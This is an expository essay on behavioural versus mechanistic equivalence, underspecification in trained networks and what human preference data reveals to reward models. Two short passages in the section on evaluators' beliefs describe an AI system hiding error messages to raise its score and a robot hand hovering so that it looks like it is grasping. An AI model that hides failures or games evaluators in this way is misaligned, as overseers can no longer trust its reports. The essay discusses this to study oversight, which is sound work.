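The most demanding standard is that both systems use the same algorithm. Applying it requires first deciding what the basic steps are. For example, a second version of insertion sort could find each number's place by comparing it with the middle of the sorted part, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. The two versions use the same algorithm if "put the number in its place" counts as one step, but not if every comparison counts as a step.

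Two systems are behaviourally equivalent over a stated set of inputs if they give the same output for each input in that set. They are mechanistically equivalent if they also reach those outputs through corresponding internal steps. Insertion sort and selection sort are behaviourally equivalent over all lists but not mechanistically equivalent.

### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence

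The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds prices partly because the bill shouldn't depend on the order of the goods. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine does it, perhaps by using Arabic numerals and adding from the rightmost digits, carrying as needed. The hardware level covers the gears or transistors. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as a cash register on very different hardware. Insertion sort and selection sort compute the same thing by different algorithms, while text sorting computes something else.

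Marr thought that researchers could tell algorithms apart by pushing them to their limits or depriving them of information, because the algorithms then tend to fail in different ways. He and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes when experiments on human vision counted against it, but they kept their theory of what the brain was computing. Birnbaum used a similar method in his experiment on prediction, where he varied the strength of the cues and found that the adding model failed.

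The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended a computational view of the mind in *Computation and cognition* (1980), held that a model of human thought must do more than give the same answers as a person. According to a University of Southampton seminar archive, he called a model weakly equivalent to a person if it matches the person's inputs and outputs, and strongly equivalent only if it also runs the same program, though the hardware may differ. By this standard, a chess machine is a valid model of a human player's thinking only if it uses the player's algorithm. In another of the seminar's discussions, a participant objected that this would make most AI useless as a model of thought. The reply was that such systems could still serve as a first approximation.

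Strong equivalence requires deciding which steps are basic, and for Pylyshyn the mind's functional architecture determines this. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Implementing Architectures* describes this architecture as the source of the primitive operations that make up algorithms, and adds that researchers need behavioural evidence that an operation is primitive. One test is whether new information can change how the operation works. Many optical illusions persist after people learn that they are illusions, which suggests that the process behind them belongs to the architecture.

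*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is more pessimistic about such evidence. It argues that none of the evidence available to cognitive scientists, including processing times and verbal reports, can decide between rival models unless the states in a model correspond to types of brain state. Sorting times show part of the difficulty. A machine that takes as long over an ordered list as over a jumbled one might be using selection sort, but it might also be using insertion sort and always waiting ten seconds before answering.

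### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to show that behaviour alone can't establish that a system is intelligent. Its programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time the user types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse sensibly for an hour, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply.

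Block argued that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, rule out intelligence. He didn't conclude that intelligent systems must reason as people do. He imagined Martians who behave just like humans but process information very differently, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

One objection is that the machine would be impossibly large. Block put the number of meaningful 20-word sentences at 10¹⁵, admitting that the figure was arbitrary. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. Daniel Dennett suggested amending that claim to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential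 explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block replied that Dennett had conceded the point by setting a condition on what happens inside the machine.

Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) accepted Block's logic but argued that it makes no practical difference. Shieber estimated that the observable universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about five bits of information per word, so there are roughly 10²⁰⁰ possible conversations of about 140 words. A machine that relied on memorised replies would therefore fail within a minute of unrestricted conversation.

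McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questioned whether such a program is as stupid as it seems. Suppose cognitive science produces a program that models a whole human mind. Given unlimited space, a second program could compute the first program's reply to every possible input in advance and store the replies in a table. McDermott argued that this table would be an optimised version of the original program, so anyone who thinks the original has mental states should think the table has them too.

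For predicting a system's answers, this dispute matters less than where its lookup table runs out. Block's machine replies as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for an hour, then has no stored replies left. Block pointed out that people can't go on forever either, but Aunt Bertha could continue for a second hour. Shieber's calculation also implies that a real system can't answer a wide range of unseen questions from memory alone. It must use some more compact rule, though its good answers don't reveal which one.

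### When a difference in reasoning affects new cases

The relation between reasoning and generalisation comes down to a short argument:

1. If two systems give the same output for every possible input, a difference in their reasoning can't make them generalise differently, because new cases are also possible inputs.
2. People check agreement on only some of the possible inputs.
3. So if a difference in reasoning leads to different answers on new cases, it does so through inputs that nobody checked.

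The first premise is true by definition if the systems don't change and "input" and "output" include everything relevant. For a chatbot, the input includes the whole conversation so far. The second premise has exceptions in small domains, but it holds for any system that accepts ordinary language.

Random sampling can put limits on how much the unchecked inputs matter. Shieber calculated that a system able to handle no more than half of all possible questions has less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting over 75% right on 100 randomly chosen ones. With 1,000 questions, the chance falls to about 1 in 10²⁷. So a fairly short test can show that a system has a general ability.

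Rare disagreements are much harder to rule out. If two systems disagree on 3 inputs in every 1,000, they still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all of 1,000 random test cases. The calculation also applies only to the distribution the test cases came from. The first shop could sample its price lists for years and measure the 99.5% figure very precisely without learning how text sorting performs at the second shop.

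Someone who suspects that a paramorphic reward model will behave badly should therefore be able to describe a kind of answer that the model would score differently than people would, such as a tidy but inaccurate answer about the French Revolution.

### Identical outputs and further training

The argument assumes that neither system changes, but developers often train a model further after testing it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's behaviour on every input within the frame.

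The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by repeatedly choosing the parents of the next generation. The researchers trained a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The two skulls look the same, but the neurons that produce them form different patterns. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. In the trained network, it appears only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns.

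Kumar and colleagues then varied single weights. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the face stayed largely intact. In the trained network, every weight they tried distorted the picture in a meaningless way. They call its internal organisation fractured, because the information behind one concept is scattered over separate pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent interfere with one another. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two internal representations cannot be told apart by their outputs but respond differently when someone intervenes on them.

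Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured networks will be worse at learning new things, because a change that should apply everywhere will reach only some of the pieces. This is plausible, but training changes many weights together in a direction chosen to reduce error, so it may avoid the distortions produced by changing a single weight. Results from networks that draw skulls also may not carry over to language models. Their language-model example is GPT-3, released in 2020, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three but got the same sum wrong each time with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign of separate mechanisms for the same arithmetic, although a single mechanism that some words disturb could produce the same errors.

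One could defend the first premise by counting future training data as part of the input. If the two skull networks do learn differently, they would then not be equivalent on every input. But a developer who had compared only their current outputs could not tell.

### Trained networks with equal scores

Ordinary training can easily produce systems that perform alike on one test and differently on another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, then a leading language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and used the same training examples. They differed only in two random factors, the starting weights of their final layer and the order of the examples.

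On the standard test, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. A harder test included pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A model that labels the second sentence as following from the first whenever both contain the same words would get every such pair wrong.

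*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntax, and the others as treating a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. It cites later work that sorted the copies by their weights instead of their answers and found almost the same two groups. Random details of training had apparently led to two different strategies, which the standard test did not detect.

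Two equally accurate models can still give different answers. If each is right 84% of the time, they could disagree on as many as 32% of the cases if they never got the same case wrong. The accuracy ranges McCoy and colleagues reported don't show how often their models gave the same answer to the same question, so some of the disagreement may have been present on the standard test, hidden by the averages.

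Two systems can also score differently on a test while being almost equally accurate overall. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation between runs of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution from which the test questions were drawn. Most of the variation in test scores came from the particular test questions. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. A developer who picks the best-scoring run may be choosing a better model or just one that happened to suit the test.

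D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the wider problem its name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. As with Hoffman's two formulas, more data from that source may not help. (Preference data add further ambiguities of their own.)

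### Two circuits for the same sum

In a small enough domain, researchers can check that two systems agree on every input and still find that they use different mechanisms. Modular addition works like a clock face. Eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 when counting in twelves. With 59 numbers instead of 12, there are only 3,481 possible pairs to add. Earlier research found that networks trained on this task represent each number as a position on a circle and add the angles, a method called the Clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that networks with a similar structure often use another method, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

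To add 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour clock, the Clock method converts them to angles of 240° and 180°. These add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is two o'clock. The Pizza method finds the midpoint of 8 and 6 on the clock face, which lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint of any pair that adds up to 2 falls on the line from 1 through the centre to 7, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for 10 and 4 because they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on the line for every answer. A network can handle such pairs by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

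Zhong and colleagues could switch a network from one algorithm to the other by changing its width and the strength of its attention, the component that combines information from different parts of the input. The switch was abrupt. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

Whether these are two algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, and several groups together identify the answer. Clock and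 Pizza networks thus combine two positions on a circle differently but share a more abstract procedure, much as the two versions of insertion do.

### One network, several explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether looking inside a network settles which algorithm it uses, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

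One common strategy for explaining a network is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then interpret its neurons as logical operations. Researchers who applied this strategy to a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each that were consistent with their neurons' activity, for a total of more than 45,000 candidate explanations.

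The other strategy starts with an algorithm and tests it by altering intermediate steps. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain neuron records whether both inputs are 1. The researcher runs the network on the inputs 1 and 1, copies that neuron's activity, and inserts it into a run on 1 and 0. The right answer for 1 and 0 is 1, but an algorithm that has wrongly recorded "both are 1" would give 0. If the network's answer also changes to 0, the explanation passes this test. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the network, and both passed every test. They found 159 perfect matches, counting the different places in the network where each algorithm could be located.

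The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a location, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions.

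These networks are tiny, and language models may be different. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but that task is still simple. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a network doesn't narrow the options enough, since many are equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a very different explanation. A better criterion might require an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. The alternative is to accept several explanations, as long as each one lets us predict what the network will do and work out how to change it.

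The claim that a reward model reasons like its evaluators means different things under different criteria, so it has to specify which steps should correspond, how finely to divide them, and what should happen when someone alters them. Otherwise one researcher could find the evaluators' algorithm in a network while another finds a rival algorithm in the same network, and both findings would pass the same tests.

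## How much can preference data reveal about the reasons behind it?

Suppose evaluators compare pairs of answers, and in every pair one answer scores 2 points higher than the other on both accuracy and length. The evaluators choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. A developer then fits a reward model that scores each answer as a weighted sum of accuracy and length. Very different weights fit these choices equally well, but they give different predictions for a new pair in which one answer is 2 points higher on accuracy and 2 points lower on length.

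| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Chance of choosing the leading answer in training | Chance of choosing the more accurate answer in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

In training, all three models score the leading answer 2 points higher, so each predicts that evaluators will prefer it 88% of the time (sigmoid(2) ≈ 0.88). Another million comparisons of the same kind would measure that rate more precisely, but would still show only that the weights on accuracy and length add up to 1. Even a weight of 3 on accuracy and −2 on length fits the data, although it would mean that evaluators dislike long answers.

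The training algorithm will still produce specific weights. If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, it ends with both at 0.5. If the developer instead records length in units a tenth of the size, the lead in length becomes 20 instead of 2. The same algorithm then attributes nearly all of the preference to length, and the prediction for the new pair falls from 0.50 to 0.12, although nothing about the evaluators has changed.

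Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, because no amount of such data would single out one explanation. It is also a very small example of the underspecification that affects neural networks. Real cues are rarely perfectly correlated, so real datasets contain some pairs that separate them. But if only one pair in a thousand does, 30,000 comparisons include about 30 such pairs, and a model that gets all of them wrong loses a tenth of a percentage point in label accuracy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general rule that comparisons determine differences in reward, and only over the range of cases they cover.

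### What unlimited data would leave open

When evaluators only compare answers to the same prompt, their choices can't show how answers to different prompts compare, even if they judge every possible pair. A developer could add 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtract 3 from the score of every answer to another without changing any predicted choice. In symbols, if r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits the data equally well for any function c. These shifts do no harm when a system picks the best answer to one prompt, but they could mislead a developer who discards every answer below a fixed score. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. If evaluators have compared poems only with other poems, a poem's score can't show whether it is better than an essay.

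Judgments of single answers can supply information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average score and a spread (the standard deviation), since people disagree more about some answers than others. Comparisons can't determine both, because doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every choice probability the same. The paper therefore adds the probability that an answer clears each of two fixed standards. For example, if 84% of evaluators place an answer above 0 and 50% place it above 1, its average and spread must both be 1.

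Tasks with several steps leave more room for ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out, for many kinds of data, which reward functions can't be told apart even with unlimited data. One ambiguity comes from moving reward between steps. Suppose a robot goes through a door to reach a charger, and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. One reward function gives 10 for the step from the door to the charger, for a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Another gives 9 for reaching the door, nothing for going on, and −10 for turning back. Under this second function, a robot that reaches the charger still earns 9, and one that turns back still earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Comparisons of complete runs therefore can't show whether people value the charger or the door, though comparisons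 of single steps can.

Records of behaviour are also ambiguous when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a shortcut gets a driver home early half the time and leaves her stuck the other half, and she chooses it over a main road worth 4 to her. She may value arriving early at 10 and getting stuck at 0, but her choice fits the reverse values just as well, because the shortcut is worth 5 on average either way. If roadworks then raise the chance of arriving early to 90%, the shortcut is worth 9 under the first set of values and 1 under the second, so the two predict opposite choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the odds in a new environment differ from those in the old one, a reward learned from behaviour may take essentially any value there, if rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

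Within a single environment, though, most of these ambiguities don't affect which behaviour is best, and learned rewards can be very useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, describes a Google Maps project that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. The survey also cites a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant. For the driver, it would be enough to see what she does after the roadworks end, or to ask her whether she likes getting stuck.

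That proof assumes the investigator knows what the person expects to happen. Rawat and Rust stress that choices alone don't determine both preferences and beliefs. The driver might care only moderately about arriving early but greatly overestimate her chances of doing so.

Skalse and colleagues show that evaluators who make mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than evaluators who don't. Error-free choices reveal only how the options rank. The frequency of errors can also reveal how much better one option is than another, but only if errors become rarer as that gap grows in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes.

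Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a reason to doubt that they do. Evaluators have limited time and notice some differences more easily than others. In Xing's model, the number that goes into the sigmoid function is

default + attention × gap

The gap is how much better the evaluator would judge one answer to be than the other after careful thought. Attention measures how strongly that gap affects the choice, and the default covers habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first. A choice rate of 88% could come from a gap of 2 with attention 1, a gap of 8 with attention 0.25, or no gap and a default of 2. Xing proves that any set of rewards can fit any set of comparisons unless something restricts the defaults. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw few evaluators noticed.

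Uneven attention can also make a model rank the wrong answer first. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst. Evaluators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are easy to see beside B. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, with C's score set to zero, gives B about 1.11 and A about 0.98, because B beats C so often.

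Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. No single set of scores could fully account for the win rates (p = 0.008), though the best set came close. Limited attention could cause this, but so could pooling votes from people with different tastes or on different prompts.

### Goals and mistakes

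Xing's model still assumes that attention never makes evaluators favour the worse answer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour can reveal if we assume nothing about how people turn goals into actions. They model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. For example, a chess player who loses every game may want to win but plan badly, or may want to lose and plan well.

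For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching a chess player in more games doesn't help identify the player's reward function, because one such planner can produce the player's moves in every game.

The obvious reply is that such a planner is absurd and that a sensible investigator would prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both planner and goals. Since running the planner on the goals produces the behaviour, this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three odd explanations come close to that minimum:

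- The person has no goals and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to perform exactly the actions they perform, and chooses perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always chooses what they want least.

An explanation that most people would accept is probably longer than the odd ones, because it must include many more details, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. We also can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the goals adds only a few characters to the program.

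The argument about opposite values is compelling if the programming language can express a reversal briefly. Someone could, however, invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it partly with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational.

People still infer each other's preferences constantly and often reach the same conclusions, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that they share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. The Bradley-Terry model relies on one such assumption, that evaluators tend to choose the answer they value more. A developer who assumed the reverse could fit the same comparisons equally well, but would train a chatbot to produce the answers evaluators reject. Developers avoid this mistake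 because they have background knowledge about people that the comparisons don't contain.

### What evaluators believe they are judging

A more useful assumption is that evaluators choose what they think is best but may be wrong about the facts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people evaluated videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball, when it was only hovering in front of the ball. A developer who assumes they approved of what the hand actually did will reward hovering. Knowing what the evaluators believed would allow the developer to reward grasping instead.

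A system may be able to influence what an evaluator believes. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a system installs software and can hide error messages, so an evaluator who sees an empty log has to guess whether an error occurred. Suppose the evaluator values a success at 10 and a failure at −10, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden error. The empty log is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the evaluator. By hiding a failure, the system raises its score from −10 to 8, even though the evaluator still values a failure at −10.

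Lang and Forré work out when a developer could correct for an evaluator's mistaken beliefs. In their model, the evaluator judges an answer by adding up the values of the features they believe it has. In one example, the evaluator doesn't notice a security flaw in one of four blocks of code. Since the evaluator thinks none of the blocks has a flaw, the feedback is compatible with flaws having any value, even a positive one.

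Adding a single block in which the evaluator notices a flaw solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives 3 points for valid code and takes off 5 for a noticed flaw. A valid block with an unnoticed flaw gets 3, and one with a noticed flaw gets −2. A developer who knows what the evaluator saw can subtract the first score from the second and recover the −5. Without that knowledge, the developer sees two blocks with the same features and contradictory scores.

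More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that evaluators believe they have seen are varied enough. The opening example didn't meet this condition because accuracy and length always varied together. The proof assumes that the developer knows which features evaluators care about and what they believe about each case. Lang and Forré propose using large AI models to approximate this knowledge, but they don't test the proposal in their paper, which is theoretical.

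### The inversion problem

Factual errors are only one reason people's choices may differ from their considered judgments. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, use that name for cases in which an algorithm predicts behaviour but its users want to know about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert opinion. They compare the task to sonar, where a submarine commander must use physics to infer the surrounding objects from the time echoes take to return.

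One example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner likes by observing what they eat. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out and orders larger bags. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner now eats far more Doritos than they want to. More observation would improve the predictions without revealing that the owner regrets eating the snacks.

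Expert judgments raise the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning, yet the data used to train diagnostic systems typically omit how long the radiologist had been working. A model fitted to an expert's judgments averages out random errors, as Dawes's equations did, but reproduces consistent ones. If tired radiologists tend to miss small fractures, a model trained on their reports will learn to miss them too.

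Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook's News Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In the United States, it ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than posts by their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Hindu users' Muslim friends lower. But when the researchers asked users how much they would like to see particular posts, they valued both groups' posts about equally.

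Kleinberg and colleagues think the News Feed learned from quick, automatic reactions. They note that Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show the bias, and that time pressure seemed to increase it in a laboratory experiment. Their explanation is plausible, but people may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they prefer posts from their own group. It is reasonable to assume that the survey answers are the real preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that every such inference needs an assumption of this kind.

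Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. When the two diverge, clicks are probably a poor guide to what people want. A company could also survey a small group of users, learn how their behaviour relates to their stated preferences, and apply the result to everyone else.

### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

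A developer can often learn a lot about evaluators' reasons by choosing better pairs. In the opening example, ten pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter would probably be enough to tell whether evaluators care about accuracy or length. They should choose the more accurate answer about nine times if they care only about accuracy, about once if they care only about length, and about five times if they weigh both equally. Birnbaum's experiment on prediction used the same approach.

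The method works only for cues that the developer thinks of. If longer answers also tend to be more formal, the ten pairs can't show whether evaluators like the length or the formality. Cues can also interact, as they did for the stockbroker who counted a high dividend differently depending on profit margins. The number of pairs needed then grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no cues have 1,024 combinations.

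Evaluators can also give reasons for their choices. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated off-road robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People watched two clips of the robot, chose the better one and ticked their reasons, such as safe clearance or a shorter path. The researchers collected 350 such choices and trained reward models to predict either the choices alone or both the choices and the reasons. Some versions added a smoothness penalty, which discourages rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one moment to the next. The researchers then trained robots on a combination of the task's own reward and the learned one, with the learned reward weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators compared the robots' paths without knowing which reward model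 had been used for each.

| Reward model trained on | Robot succeeded (weight 0.1 / 0.2) | Annotators preferred its path (weight 0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Choices, with smoothness penalty | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoothness penalty | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

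Reason labels helped a great deal compared with choices alone, but the smoothness penalty, which contains no information about people's reasons, did about as well or better. The labels may therefore have helped mainly by stabilizing a model trained on very little data. The experiment also didn't check whether the reward depended on the reasons people gave. The network predicted reasons and rewards through separate outputs, so it could have learned to name "safe clearance" correctly while basing the reward on something else. Training on written rationales raises a similar difficulty. The labels can also be inaccurate because people don't always know their own reasons well, as the rheumatologists' stated policies suggest.

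People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Psychologists often describe this with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary for one of the options. A larger gap in value between the options makes the evidence accumulate faster, so choices become quicker and more one-sided. With boundaries at +½ and −½, the gap equals the share of people choosing the better option minus one half, all divided by the average decision time. If 88% choose the better option and take 0.19 units of time on average, the gap is (0.88 − 0.5) / 0.19 = 2.

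Xing measured how much information response times add to choices, using an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The true gap between the bars' distances from the target was known for every choice. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. A single response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, which is far more than the choice did but still very little. Judging angles is also much simpler than judging chatbot answers.

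Other work finds response times useful for learning preferences. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that they let a model learn from fewer comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't adapt to every possible new person from a few examples of their choices alone, but that it can if it is also given response times and people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes. However, *ResponseRank*, which uses response times to estimate the strength of preferences, still can't compare scores for poems with scores for essays if no comparisons connect them.

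Xing hopes that response times could also separate a near-tie from a large difference that evaluators failed to notice. The experiment with the bars doesn't test this, and the drift-diffusion model gives a reason to doubt it. If an evaluator barely notices a flaw, evidence about it accumulates slowly, so decisions would be slow and choices nearly even, as they would be for two equally good answers.

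The same experiment recorded where people looked. For a given gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 71%. This was almost as large as the effect of a one-step difference in the true gap. The experiment didn't control where people looked, so looking longer at a bar may have led them to choose it, or they may have looked longer because they were already about to choose it. With written answers, eye-tracking could show that an evaluator never read the sentence with the false date, which would rule out the date as a reason for the choice, but it couldn't show that someone who read the sentence recognised the error.

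Economists often infer beliefs from choices, which is easier when people's goals are obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred professional tennis servers' beliefs about their chances with different serves by assuming they wanted to win the game. A reward model is supposed to learn evaluators' goals, so its developer can't take those goals as known in the same way.

Developers could instead ask evaluators, before they choose between two answers, whether they think either contains a factual error. If someone says that an inaccurate answer looks correct and then prefers it, the developer has no reason to conclude that this person likes inaccuracy. Asking would supply some of the information that Lang and Forré's method needs. But the question may also prompt evaluators to look for errors they would otherwise have missed, so their choices may no longer show how they judge answers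 when they aren't asked.

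## Do reward models respond to the same features as the people they learned from?

Researchers can test what a reward model responds to by changing only one feature of an answer and measuring how the score changes. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score by 0.19, so it scored higher than the correct one.

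To compare the model with people, the researcher shows people the same altered answers. If people mark an answer down for the wrong term but ignore the extra clause, they and the model respond to different features, no matter how often they agree on ordinary pairs. The researcher can't detect this from label accuracy, because the better answer in an ordinary pair is often also longer and tidier.

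### Style against substance

RM-Bench applies this method to questions about general facts, code, mathematics and safety. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. In the three "easy" comparisons the right answer has the fuller style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the wrong answer has the fuller style. Random guessing would score 50% at each level.

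| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (best average in 2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (newer) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |

The first two models have almost the same average accuracy but opposite biases. The BTRM model usually picks the fuller answer, whether or not it is correct, while SOLAR does better when the correct answer is the plainer one. A developer who saw only their averages would have no reason to expect this difference.

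Scores have risen a lot since 2024. The last row comes from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8% for a related model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Even if that model got every easy and normal comparison right, it would need at least 78% on the hard ones to reach that average. So a model trained on comparisons can favor correctness over these styles, although other styles may still affect its choices.

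RM-Bench compares reward models' preferences with correct answers, not with people's choices. Human evaluators might also prefer a long, well-formatted proof that contains a subtle error.

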